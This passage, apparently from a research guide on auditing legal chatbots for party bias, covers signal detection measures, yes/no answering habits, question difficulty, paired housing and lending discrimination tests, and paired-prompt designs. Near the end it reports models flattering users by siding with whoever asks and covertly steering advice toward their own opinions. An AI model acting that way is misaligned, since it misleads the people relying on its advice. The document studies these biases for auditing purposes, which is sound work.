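Another reason to calculate *c* is that the gap between two error rates shrinks on easy questions. If Chatbot B took an easier test on which its *d*′ was 4, with the same criterion of 0.40, it would wrongly answer 5.5 percent of the questions where the worker is right and 0.8 percent of those where the employer is right. The gap would fall from 15 points to less than 5, even though the lean had not changed. An audit made up of textbook questions could easily miss the lean.

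*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) provides evidence that ability and criterion can move separately in language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth asked 13 models to handle safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit. Of the variation that other factors didn't explain, the kind of prompt explained about 29 percent for *c* but only 8 percent for *d*′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, though the three frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests each. System prompts could plausibly shift a legal chatbot's criterion in the same way, so an auditor should test the chatbot with the system prompt that its users get.

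The formulas give an infinite *z* if a model makes no errors on one kind of question. To avoid this, Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction, which in effect adds half an error and half a correct answer to the counts for each kind.

The formulas also assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of question. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models, using the probability each model gave its own trivia answers as the evidence for whether they were right. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions, and in the two chat-trained models the ratio between them was often around 0.6. If Chatbot A's spreads had that ratio, with the wider one on worker-right questions, its calculated *d*′ would rise from 2.56 to 2.71 if its criterion were raised until it erred on only 5 percent of employer-right questions, although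 its ability hadn't changed. Small differences in *d*′ between chatbots therefore mean little.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that ratings can reveal unequal spreads that yes-or-no answers can't. An auditor could ask the model to rate how likely the worker is to be right and repeat the calculation at several cutoffs. Another check comes from *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognize AI-written text. It deliberately shifted the models' bias by changing the order of the options or stating that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts came from AI. If the theory fits, such changes should move the criterion without changing the models' ability to tell the texts apart.

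### Habits of answering yes or no

A *c* of 0.40 shows that Chatbot B leans against the worker on these questions, but the cause may have nothing to do with workers. If every question has the form "Does my employer owe me overtime?", "yes" always favors the worker, so a model that tends to answer "no" to any question will look biased toward employers.

Reversing the wording shows whether a model favors employers or tends to answer "no". "Can my employer refuse to pay me overtime?" concerns the same rule, but now "no" favors the worker. The table compares two models that have the same error rates under the original wording. Under both wordings, one gets 20 percent of questions wrong when the correct answer is "yes" and 5 percent when it is "no". The other makes more errors that favor employers, whichever wording is used.

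| | "Yes" favors the worker: errors on worker-right / employer-right questions | "No" favors the worker: errors on worker-right / employer-right questions |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering "no" | 20% / 5% | 5% / 20% |
| Lean toward employers | 20% / 5% | 20% / 5% |

The model with the habit errs on 12.5 percent of each kind when its error rates are averaged over both wordings, so its apparent bias disappears. The other model's rates stay at 20 and 5 percent.

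These habits can be strong and are hard to predict. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models nine tasks based on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. One wording offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Others asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, switching from two options to a yes-or-no question produced 31 to 203 percent more answers against the first option ("valid" in this example), with an increase in all five models. Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" in English, even when "no" means agreement.

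The reversed questions complicate that conclusion. A consistent model will answer "no" to exactly one of "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of its answers should be "no". In Braun's English results, GPT-4o answered "no" 53 percent of the time, but the other four models did so only 35 to 42 percent of the time, which suggests that they tend to answer "yes". Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 41 percent of the time in English and 55 percent in German, but the tasks also differed between languages, so language may not be the only reason for the gap.

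Reversing a question's wording doesn't catch every effect of how the question is asked. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 721 of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts when asked whether they were valid, and 642 when asked whether it disagreed that they were valid. An auditor who compared only these two results would see a stable lean toward voiding clauses, which usually favors the consumer. But when offered "valid" or "void", the model chose "void" for only 311 of the same clauses, which suggests no such lean. However, Braun always put "valid" first, and the model may have preferred the first option.

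Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found that models' habits in judging clinical notes changed with the language. They gave 15 models pairs of notes in English, Chinese or Japanese. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence, which made one of them wrong, and the model judged each note separately. Random guessing gets both notes right about 25 percent of the time. Averaged over four test sets, 13 of the 15 models did worse than that, usually because they gave the same verdict on both notes.

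Gemma 3 4B, for example, flagged 94.2 percent of the notes with errors but cleared only 7.2 percent of the correct ones. Its *d*′ was about 0.1 and its *c* about −1.5, which means it had almost no ability to tell the two kinds of notes apart and a strong tendency to report errors. F1 scores obscured this problem, since on one English test set the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest rates of getting both notes right.

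Eight of the 15 models switched between over-reporting errors, under-reporting them and being roughly balanced, depending on the test set. Qwen 3 8B reported an error in 36 percent of Chinese notes and 69 percent of Japanese ones, although errors were also more common in the Japanese set. Seven models went from over-reporting to under-reporting on at least one test set when prompted to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini did much better on the one set it was tested on, getting both notes right in 42.3 percent of pairs. Even so, an auditor should not assume that a tendency measured in English will be the same in another language or under another prompt.

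Newer and larger models have such biases too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models with 20 moral dilemmas, in which the wording, the order of the options and their labels were varied independently. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and a separate pull of 0.21 toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull toward either word, but it had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict when the options carried neutral labels such as A and B. Reversing the wording of yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this, because the word and the verdict always change together.

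Huang also found that the habits mattered most on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and almost disappeared where it strongly favored one option. They may therefore matter less on settled law that a model can state accurately. The simplest way to avoid them is to ask for a free-text answer instead of a yes or no. When the models answered in free text and a second model recorded each decision, two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers. An auditor can ask an open question such as "What does my employer owe me?", which is closer to how people use chatbots, and have the coder determine whom the answer favors.

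### Unequal difficulty

Worker-right questions may also be harder than employer-right ones, for instance if they more often depend on an exception or a recent change in the law. In an audit with 100 questions of each kind, 80 of the worker-right questions might be hard and 20 easy, with the proportions reversed for employer-right questions. A model that gets 20 percent of hard questions and 5 percent of easy ones wrong, for both kinds, will then make 17 errors that favor employers and 8 that favor workers. Comparing error rates separately for hard and easy questions removes the gap.

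A model's tendency to favor "yes" or "no" can also combine with the effect of difficulty. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that four models' tendency to answer "no" was strongest on questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. A question about an obscure entitlement, worded so that "yes" favors the worker, would produce errors for both reasons. Offering an "I don't know" option generally reduced the tendency. Step-by-step reasoning tended to make it worse, though it reduced the errors in Shafiei and colleagues' arithmetic tests, so an auditor can't rely on reasoning to remove such tendencies.

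The error rates alone can't show whether Chatbot B leans toward employers or the worker-right questions are harder. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, Chatbot B scores ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 on worker-right questions and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 on employer-right ones. The gap of 1.56 could come entirely from a lean, entirely from difficulty or from any mixture of the two. Signal detection theory doesn't solve this problem, because harder worker-right questions would also make *c* positive.

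Exam designers face the same problem when they check whether a question is unfair to one group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example of five questions answered by two equally able groups. The first three questions are equally hard for both groups, and the last two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. An analyst who mistakenly treats the fifth question as fair will conclude that this group is more able by 0.8 and that the first three questions are harder for it by the same amount. Both accounts fit the answers exactly, so the analyst needs outside information about which questions are fair to choose between them.

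In a legal audit, experts could rate each question's difficulty before the test, or the auditor could estimate it from law students' error rates. The auditor can then match questions where the worker is right with questions of similar difficulty where the employer is right. The match will be imperfect, because questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models.

Another source is the performance of other models. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave roughly 80 models questions about local culture in 13 countries or regions, and general questions that required no local knowledge. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, with the formula

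P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability with that kind of question in that language and *b* is the difficulty of the question. In most languages, the models did no better on the cultural questions in the local language than in English. After the researchers subtracted the models' general advantage in English, the local language came out ahead in 98 percent of the comparisons. An adjustment can therefore reverse the result that raw accuracy suggests.

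In a bias audit, difficulty estimates from other models can hide a bias that those models share. If all the models lean toward employers, they will do badly on questions where the worker is right, and the calculation will treat those questions as hard. The audit can then show only whether a chatbot leans more than the others do. The estimates may also fail to carry over to another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that an average of 48.3 percent of questions on a mathematics test and 31.8 percent on a general knowledge test shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English.

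Comparing two versions of the same question avoids much of this problem, because what makes the question hard is largely the same in both. But matching and pairing only measure whether the model favors one party on similarly hard questions. If the questions people actually ask are harder when the worker is right, workers will receive more wrong answers even from a model that favors neither party, so an audit based on real questions should also report the unmatched rates.

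## How paired tests in housing and lending separate chance from discrimination

According to Oh and Yinger, scholars and community groups in the United States began using paired inquiries in the 1950s to investigate housing discrimination. As with a chatbot, a difference within one pair may be due to chance, because a housing agent may treat two people differently for reasons unrelated to who they are.

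### A housing test from start to finish

Turner, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, describe how the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, tested landlords and real estate agents in 2001 for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The researchers picked the advertisement for each test at random, so they didn't test only agents already under suspicion. For rentals, a staff member called ahead to check that the apartment was available and ask about the rent and number of bedrooms. A computer system then assigned both testers an income, savings, debts and a credit standing that qualified them for the apartment. The testers also received comparable jobs, families and housing preferences. In the national study that began in 2000, partners also resembled each other in age, gender and dress, according to the National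 Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002).

A coordinator briefed each tester in person and gave them a script. A random draw determined who went first. Each tester asked about the advertised apartment, then about similar ones, then about anything else that might suit, and tried to see at least three. Testers expressed no neighborhood preference and never submitted an application or agreed to a credit check.

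After each visit, the tester filled in a standard form about what the agent had said and offered. The testers didn't compare notes or judge whether the agent had discriminated. Researchers compared the forms later. Testers also had to write a full account of about one visit in ten. They didn't know in advance which visits these would be, which discouraged them from making up a visit or skipping part of the script.

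A paired test works only if the agent notices the feature that differs between the testers. For the 2012 national study, coders guessed each tester's race or ethnicity, some from a name and a voice recording and others from a photograph as well. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports that testers whom coders could easily identify as minorities faced more discrimination than minority testers who might pass for white.

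In one rental test from 2012, an agent showed the white tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment. When the Hispanic tester arrived two hours later, the agent said nothing was available. That could be discrimination. It's also possible, though less likely, that both apartments were rented in those two hours, and the testers' two forms aren't enough to rule that out.

### The national studies

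HUD has funded a national study about once a decade. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) traces the series back to 1977, when researchers ran 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas to compare the treatment of Black and white homeseekers. It was not unusual then for agents to tell Black testers that no homes were available, or to refuse to meet them. The 1989 study added Hispanic testers and found about as much discrimination against Black homeseekers as in 1977, though in subtler forms.

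According to the Urban Institute, the third study began in 2000 with 4,600 tests in 23 metropolitan areas and later added national figures for Asian homeseekers. Discrimination against Black homeseekers and Hispanic buyers had fallen since 1989, but the researchers found no significant change for Hispanic renters.

The fourth study, in 2012, was the largest. HUD reports 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, with 4,838 tests for rentals and 3,209 for sales. By then, agents nearly always met minority testers and told them about at least one home, but mentioned fewer homes to them than to white testers. Black renters learned of 11.4 percent fewer apartments than equally qualified white renters, Hispanic renters 12.5 percent fewer, and Asian renters 9.8 percent fewer.

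The trend is only approximate, because the housing market and the method both changed. In 1977, researchers sampled advertisements once from each area's main newspaper, while in 2012 they sampled continuously from websites such as Craigslist. Turner and colleagues also think the 2012 figures understate discrimination. The testers were clearly well qualified, and other research suggests agents discriminate more against people with marginal qualifications. The tests also ended before anyone applied for a lease or a loan.

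An unrepresentative sample of neighborhoods mattered less. In *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, Pitingolo and Ross (2015) reweighted the tests to match where homes had become available. White renters were still told about more apartments more often than Black renters were, and the gap barely changed, from 9.0 to 9.4 percentage points.

### Gross and net measures

That 9.0 is a net measure. In the 2012 rental tests in which a white and a Black tester both met an agent, the agent mentioned the same number of apartments to both in 54.1 percent of tests. The white tester heard about more apartments in 27.5 percent, and the Black tester in 18.5 percent. The gross measure is the 27.5 percent, and the net measure is the difference between 27.5 and 18.5. The table shows it alongside three other outcomes from the same study.

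| Outcome in white–Black rental tests, 2012 | White tester favored | Black tester favored | Net measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got an appointment | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| Told that any apartment was available | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| Told of more apartments | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 |
| Saw more apartments | 16.9% | 14.1% | 2.8 |

The gross measure includes differences that arise by chance. As Turner and James point out, another customer may rent the apartment between the two visits, or an agent in a hurry to get home may show less to whoever comes late in the afternoon. Chance should hurt white and Black testers about equally often, since the order of the visits is random. If chance explains all the tests that favored the Black tester, it probably also explains about 18.5 of the 27.5 percentage points that favored the white tester, which would leave 9 points for discrimination.

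But some agents may favor minority testers because of their race. Turner and colleagues suggest that a minority landlord may prefer tenants of the same race, or that an agent may think minority customers need more help. An agent may also avoid showing white customers apartments in minority neighborhoods. A simple model shows how this affects the net measure. Let *w* be the share of tests in which race leads the agent to favor the white tester, *m* the share in which it leads the agent to favor the minority tester, and *r* the share in which chance favors either one of them:

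tests favoring the white tester (gross measure) = *w* + *r*

tests favoring the minority tester = *m* + *r*

net measure = (*w* + *r*) − (*m* + *r*) = *w* − *m*

The chance differences cancel, so the net measure is *w* − *m*, which equals *w* only if *m* is zero. The 2012 figures fit *w* = 9, *m* = 0 and *r* = 18.5, but they fit *w* = 14, *m* = 5 and *r* = 13.5 equally well. In the second case, agents discriminate against Black renters in 14 percent of tests, although the net measure is still 9. Researchers therefore usually treat the net measure as a lower bound on discrimination and the gross measure as an upper bound. Neither bound is strict, partly because chance can also hide discrimination, as when an agent who meant to withhold something from the Black tester forgets to mention it to the white tester.

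The possible error in the net measure depends on how often agents treat the two testers differently. In this model, *m* can't be larger than the share of tests that favored the minority tester. When the outcome was whether testers were told that any apartment was available, that share was 2.1 percent, so the net measure of 0.9 could be at most 2.1 points too low. When the outcome was the number of apartments, the net measure could be up to 18.5 points too low. Pitingolo and Ross doubt that the real error is close to that size, because agents steered customers by race far too rarely to produce an error that large.

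Chance differences also accumulate when researchers combine many kinds of treatment into one overall result. A companion volume by Turner, Ross and colleagues (2003) does this in two ways for white and Black renters in the study that began in 2000. The first ranks 14 kinds of treatment by importance, starting with whether the advertised apartment was available, and counts each test as favoring the tester who was treated better on the highest-ranked item where their treatment differed. By this measure, agents favored the white tester in 50.1 percent of tests and the Black tester in 41.7 percent.

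The second way counted a test only if one tester did better on at least one item and the other did better on none, which lowered the figures to 20.3 and 16.9 percent. Someone who reported only the gross measure could use the same visits to say that agents favored white renters half the time or a fifth of the time. The net measures, 8.4 and 3.3 points, differ by less. The researchers had fixed the ranking without looking at the results.

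### Three-person tests

The net measure assumes that chance explains every test in which the minority tester did better. Researchers can check this by sending two people of the same race to the same agent, because race can't explain a difference in how the agent treats them.

In 2001, the Urban Institute ran a pilot with three testers per advertisement, using Black and white testers in Baltimore and Hispanic and non-Hispanic white testers in Miami. The pilot included 142 rental tests and 131 sales tests. In half the tests, a minority tester went first, followed by two white testers, and in the other half, a white tester went first, followed by two minority testers. The two testers of the same race always visited one after the other, because a longer gap than in an ordinary paired test would have allowed more chance events between their visits. They went last so that the first two visits would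 still make a complete paired test if the agent became suspicious of a third similar customer or the third visit fell through.

The researchers then compared how often the minority tester did better than the white tester with how often one tester did better than another of the same race. They counted same-race differences in one direction only, to keep the two figures comparable. If chance explains all the tests that favored minority testers, the two figures should be about equal. The table gives two typical results and two exceptions. (The first column includes a few tests in which the third tester never completed a visit.)

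| Treatment | White tester favored | Minority tester favored | One same-race tester favored over the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told of more apartments, Baltimore | 31.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Told of more apartments, Miami | 34.2% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| Asked to fill in a rental application, Baltimore | 10.0% | 29.0% | 8.7% |
| Told that they qualified to buy, Miami | 34.3% | 6.2% | 32.3% |

In Baltimore, an agent was as likely to tell one tester about more apartments than another of the same race as to favor a Black tester over a white one. The applications are different. Agents asked only the Black tester to fill one in about three times as often as chance would explain, so they may have been treating Black renters differently on purpose. (Whether being asked to apply is a favor or a hurdle is another matter.)

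In the last row, two testers of the same ethnicity got different answers almost as often as the white tester did better than the Hispanic one. Subtracting the first rate from the second leaves a gap of only about 2 points, whereas an ordinary paired test would give a net measure of 28.6 points and suggest severe discrimination. An annex to the first volume of HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* offers a possible reason for a similar pattern in preliminary results. Agents who fear a discrimination complaint may take more care to be consistent when customers of different races arrive close together, which would reduce the differences between races without changing those within a race. The sample is also small, with the last row comparing about 4 tests with about 21, out of 65.

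Across both cities, the two figures differed significantly in 6 of 80 comparisons, four at the 95 percent standard and two only at the looser 90 percent standard. Chance alone would produce an average of four differences at the 95 percent standard in 80 comparisons. In five of the six significant comparisons, the same-race figure was higher, the opposite of what researchers would expect if agents often favored minority testers because of race. Turner and colleagues conclude that most, and perhaps all, of the treatment favoring minority testers was random. They call the result preliminary, and with 65 to 73 tests in each group, the pilot could easily have missed a modest tendency to favor minority testers.

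Still, the pilot is a good argument for measuring chance directly. This is easier with AI than with landlords, because sending a third person to every agent is expensive and may reveal the test, while asking a chatbot the same question again costs very little.

### Unseen differences between testers

Repeating a paired test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove a difference between testers that is present every time. According to an appendix to a National Academies workshop report, testers' real education and work experience may affect how they behave during a visit, whatever profile the researchers assign. If the white testers in a study happen to be more confident, they may get more help from agents in every test. More tests with the same people would then measure the gap more precisely without showing how much of it came from confidence rather than race.

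Researchers can avoid this by replacing people with paper or email applications that differ only in the name. But an objection that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised in 1993 about tests of employers applies even to these applications. They argued that a test can find a gap between two groups that are equally good on average and held to the same standard, if the qualities that researchers don't control vary more in one group than in the other.

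Suppose an employer interviews every applicant, Black or white, whom it rates at 60 or more out of 100. The rating depends partly on the application and partly on qualities that the researchers can't see. On average, the unseen qualities affect the ratings of Black and white applicants equally, but their effect has a standard deviation of 5 points for white applicants and 10 for Black applicants. The table shows who gets an interview if the ratings follow a normal curve.

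| Application | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (average rating 70) | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Weak (average rating 50) | 2.3% | 15.9% |

When applications are strong, nearly everyone is above the cutoff, but more people in the more variable group fall below it. If the more variable group is Black applicants, a researcher who sent only strong applications would wrongly report discrimination against them. When applications are weak, more people in that group reach the cutoff, so a researcher who sent only weak ones would wrongly report discrimination against white applicants.

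The same thing can hide real discrimination. If the employer requires a rating of 70 from Black applicants and 60 from white ones, 2.3 percent of the weak applications from each group will lead to an interview. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman 1998) concludes that audits "can find discrimination when none exists and can disguise it when it does."

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark (2011) accepts the objection and shows how to correct for it, which requires varying the quality of the applications within each group. Suppose some applications in the example average 65 instead of 70. The interview rate falls from 97.7 to 84.1 percent for white applicants and from 84.1 to 69.1 percent for Black applicants. The function *z* from signal detection theory converts these rates to positions on the normal curve, which drop from 2.0 to 1.0 for white applicants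 and from 1.0 to 0.5 for Black applicants.

The same five points moved Black applicants half as many standard deviations, so their unseen qualities must vary twice as much. White applicants average 70, which is two standard deviations of 5 points above their cutoff, so that cutoff is 60. Black applicants also average 70, which is one standard deviation of 10 points above their cutoff, so theirs is 60 too. The employer therefore holds both groups to the same standard. In a real study, researchers don't know the standard deviations in points, but they need only the ratio between them for this calculation.

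The correction assumes that employers value a better application equally in both groups. If they discount a Black applicant's qualifications by half, the correction will treat that discrimination as a difference in variability, because the two produce the same data. A researcher who varies several qualifications can partly check this assumption, since each qualification should give the same ratio of effects between the groups. The check would reveal a larger discount on one qualification, but not an equal discount on all of them.

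This objection also applies to the housing studies, because nearly all the testers looked well qualified. A gap measured at one level of qualification may shrink, grow or reverse at another, though this doesn't show that the studies' results are wrong.

### Mortgage lending

Lending is harder to test than housing because the most important decision comes after a formal application, and a tester who gave a false income on a US mortgage application could be committing a federal crime. Paired tests of lenders therefore stop at the inquiry stage. To learn how lenders treat applications, investigators have to compare the files of real applicants.

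The Urban Institute tested lenders in person for HUD in Los Angeles and Chicago and published the results in 2002 as *All Other Things Being Equal*. Black and Hispanic testers, each paired with a white tester with roughly equal finances, asked lenders what they could borrow and on what terms. The researchers focused on this early stage because people whom lenders discourage from applying never appear in statistics on rejected applications. They concluded that in both cities Black and Hispanic homebuyers faced a significant risk of being treated less favorably than comparable white homebuyers.

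Email allows tighter control, since researchers can fix every word of an inquiry. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, emailed mortgage loan officers under names typical of Black or white Americans and also varied the credit score. The net measure of replies favored white names by 1.8 percentage points. A Black name reduced the chance of a reply by as much as a credit score 71 points lower. Loan officers also sent more details to applicants with white names and followed up with them more often. Because the researchers varied a qualification as well as race, the experiment collected the kind of data that Neumark's correction requires.

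An email experiment measures replies, so it can't show who gets a loan. To check loan decisions for discrimination, US bank examiners have used comparative file review, which the regulators set out in their *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009). They look mainly at marginal applicants, because almost any lender will approve an excellent application and reject a hopeless one, whatever the applicant's race. Discrimination is more likely where the lender has to use judgment.

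Suppose a bank normally rejects anyone whose debt payments would exceed 43 percent of income. It has turned down three Black applicants for this reason, with ratios of 44, 47 and 52 percent. The examiner takes the strongest of these applicants, at 44 percent, as the benchmark and looks for approved white applicants who were no better qualified. If there are three, at 45, 46 and 48 percent, the bank has to explain each approval. It might show that one applicant had large savings and another had a long record of repaying the bank's loans. An exception that it can't explain is evidence of disparate treatment. Examiners also compare how much help applicants got. A loan officer may have suggested to a white applicant that paying off a credit card would lower the ratio, and said nothing to a Black applicant in the same position.

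These borrowers have their own finances rather than assigned ones, so two files never match as closely as two testers do. Examiners rely on the bank's explanations to make up for the looser match, but a bank can invent a reason afterward. Counting only the exceptions made for white applicants also produces something like a gross measure. The bank may have approved Black applicants with weaker files than white applicants it rejected, and an examiner has to search for those cases too to learn whether the exceptions favor one group.

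### One test as evidence, many tests as a rate

A lawsuit can be based on what one agent told one tester. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue over false information that no apartments were available, even though she had never intended to rent one. Turner and James explain that courts want a specific set of facts about particular people more than evidence of a general pattern. Researchers need evidence of the pattern but don't have to be certain about any single visit.

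The two kinds of testing therefore differ in design. Researchers sample agents at random and follow the same script every time. Investigators building a case go where they suspect discrimination, adapt to what happens and write down exactly what the agent said. They also send a minority tester between two white ones. If the agent tells the first tester that an apartment is available, the second that it is gone and the third that it is available again, it is hard to argue that somebody rented it between visits.

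Without such details, one test proves little. If fair agents favor the white tester by chance in 18.5 percent of tests, as may have been the case in 2012, testing 1,000 fair agents once each will produce about 185 results that look like discrimination. Three tests of the same agent that all favor the white tester are much stronger evidence, because a fair agent would produce that result only about once in 160 tries if the chance differences are independent. About six of the 1,000 fair agents would still do so, and an investigator who tests many agents and reports only the worst should therefore expect some of them to be fair.

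A low net rate also doesn't show that any particular agent treats customers equally, because agents who discriminate against minority customers can be offset by others who favor them. Under HUD's contract, the researchers hand over the individual results, but nobody may use them as evidence against a particular agent. HUD can use them only to decide where to send investigators, who must then run their own new tests.

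## Paired prompts for language models

Chatbots are in some ways easier to test in pairs than housing agents are. Two prompts can be identical except for the feature under test, whereas two housing testers with the same income and script still differ in voice and manner. Each prompt can also go into a new session that carries nothing over from the last. In a housing study, the apartment may be rented between visits or the agent may grow suspicious. Repeating a test is also cheap. For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent ChatGPT 395,200 prompts in 24 hours for $107.60, while HUD's largest housing study had 8,047 tests.

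Employers and workers, or landlords and tenants, don't have the same rights, so the correct answer to a legal question can change when an auditor swaps the parties. A housing agent should give Black and white testers the same information, so a consistent difference in what they are told is suspicious. But in a city where a landlord needs a legal reason to end a tenancy, a tenant usually doesn't. A chatbot asked whether each can end the tenancy without a reason can correctly answer "no" for the landlord and "yes" for the tenant. An auditor who only compared the two answers would record a bias toward tenants. Auditors therefore need to establish the correct answer for each party before the test.

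### Three kinds of pair

An asker swap puts the same facts and law to the chatbot twice, once from each party. Here is one about overtime:

- Asked by the worker: "I work in a warehouse in Texas and earn $20 an hour. Last week I worked 41 hours, and my employer paid me $20 for each of them. How much more, if anything, does my employer owe me for that week?"
- Asked by the employer: "I own a warehouse in Texas and employ a worker who earns $20 an hour. Last week she worked 41 hours, and I paid her $20 for each of them. How much more, if anything, do I owe her for that week?"

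The correct answer to both is $10, because US federal law requires time and a half for the 41st hour. (The prompts name Texas because some other states have overtime rules of their own.)

A fact flip changes one fact so that the other party becomes right. If the 41 hours become 39, the week contains no overtime and the employer owes nothing more, whichever party asks. The clinical notes that Zhang and Beheshti used, which differed by one sentence, were also fact flips. When a rule has no numerical threshold, an auditor can change another kind of fact. For the housing voucher question that the MyCity chatbot answered incorrectly, the auditor could change the landlord's building to one of the small ones that the city exempts.

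An identical repeat is the same prompt sent again in a new session. Any difference between the two answers is due to chance, like a difference in how one housing agent treats two testers of the same race.

Auditors need to be careful about how they use repeats. Suppose a chatbot answers the worker's version of a question correctly 95 percent of the time and the employer's version 85 percent. If an auditor sends each version once, exactly one of the two answers will be right in 18.5 percent of tries. But two copies of the same version will also split in this way 17.5 percent of the time, on average. Judged by how often the answers differ, the asker seems hardly to matter. In general, if the chatbot's accuracy is *p* for one version and *q* for the other,

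splits between versions − average splits within a version = (*p* − *q*)²

so a gap of 10 percentage points adds only 0.1², or 1 point. The net measure from the housing studies doesn't shrink like this. The worker gets the only right answer in 14.25 percent of pairs and the employer in 4.25 percent, and the difference is the full 10 points.

Repeating each prompt also shows whether opposite biases are canceling out in the net measure. Housing researchers can't easily check this because they usually test each agent only once. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question 50 times as the worker and 50 times as the employer, then estimate the gap for that question. If the chatbot favors employers on overtime and workers on sick leave, the separate gaps will show it even if the average gap is zero.

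### Siding with the user and favoring a party

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. In a dispute, a sycophantic model can favor whichever party is asking. An asker swap and a fact flip can distinguish this from a lean toward one party only when used together.

The table gives error rates for two hypothetical chatbots, D and E. Chatbot D favors the user, whether worker or employer. It errs on 5 percent of questions when the user is right and 15 percent when the user is wrong. Chatbot E favors employers, whoever asks. It errs on 15 percent of questions when the worker is right and 5 percent when the employer is right.

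| | Worker is right (41 hours) | Employer is right (39 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker asks | D: 5%, E: 15% | D: 15%, E: 5% |
| Employer asks | D: 15%, E: 15% | D: 5%, E: 5% |

Chatbots D and E have the same error rates when the employer asks, so only prompts in the worker's voice can distinguish them. If only employers use a tool and an auditor tests it only with their questions, the auditor can't tell which kind of chatbot it is. The MyCity chatbot, which the city built for business owners, came close to this situation.

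Two subtractions summarize the table:

party gap = average error rate on worker-right questions − average error rate on employer-right questions

user gap = average error rate when the asker is wrong − average error rate when the asker is right

Chatbot D has a party gap of 0 and a user gap of 10 points, while Chatbot E has a party gap of 10 points and a user gap of 0. A chatbot can also have both gaps, as Chatbot F does, at 10 points each. When workers ask, Chatbot F errs on 12 percent of each kind of question. When employers ask, it errs on 22 percent of worker-right questions and 2 percent of employer-right ones. Chatbot F would pass a test that used only workers' prompts, because its lean toward employers and its lean toward the user cancel out on those prompts and make the error rates equal.

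A chatbot whose only bias is toward the user can still move money from one group to another if one group uses it more. Suppose Chatbot D gets 1,000 questions, 900 of them from employers, and that employers and workers are each right half the time, regardless of who asks. It will make 70 errors that favor employers and 30 that favor workers. The full table therefore shows the chatbot's tendency, but estimating its effects also requires knowing who asks, which is hard to learn from public sources. The Reddit accounts that Owens and colleagues collected came largely from individuals, and a company that asks a chatbot about a tenant or a former employee has little reason to post about it.

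*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for questions without a correct answer, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. The paper put 220 such questions to six models, each time stating which side the user leaned toward. It separates "conviction", where the model pushes its own position whatever the user thinks, from "compliance", where it adopts the user's. It concludes that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions, so an auditor should check for this as well as for siding with the user.

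Changing the asker from a warehouse worker to a warehouse owner also makes the asker sound richer, and a chatbot may respond to that difference. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's employment advice was 0.48 standard deviations more positive in tone for users who seemed to have high social status. Qwen-2.5's advice was 0.37 standard deviations less positive for those users. An auditor can pair a struggling café owner with a well-paid engineer in some of the prompts, so that the employer doesn't always have higher status.

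The parties also need different advice. The worker should learn the deadline for a claim, and the employer should learn which records to keep. A lawyer would emphasize the arguments that help their client, and a chatbot can reasonably do the same. The comparison should cover only what the two answers should share, such as the amount owed. Some models go well beyond emphasizing helpful arguments. Zhang and colleagues found that models acting as lawyers accepted the client's account of a dispute without checking it, then supported it with sound legal knowledge.

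### Sixty disputes with both sides in the prompt

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) ran the most tightly controlled test so far of whether a model's answer changes with which party asks. They wrote 60 disputes in 15 categories, including overhanging trees, workplace conflicts, loans, inheritance and child custody. For each dispute, they fixed a set of facts and wrote two paragraphs, one from each party's point of view.

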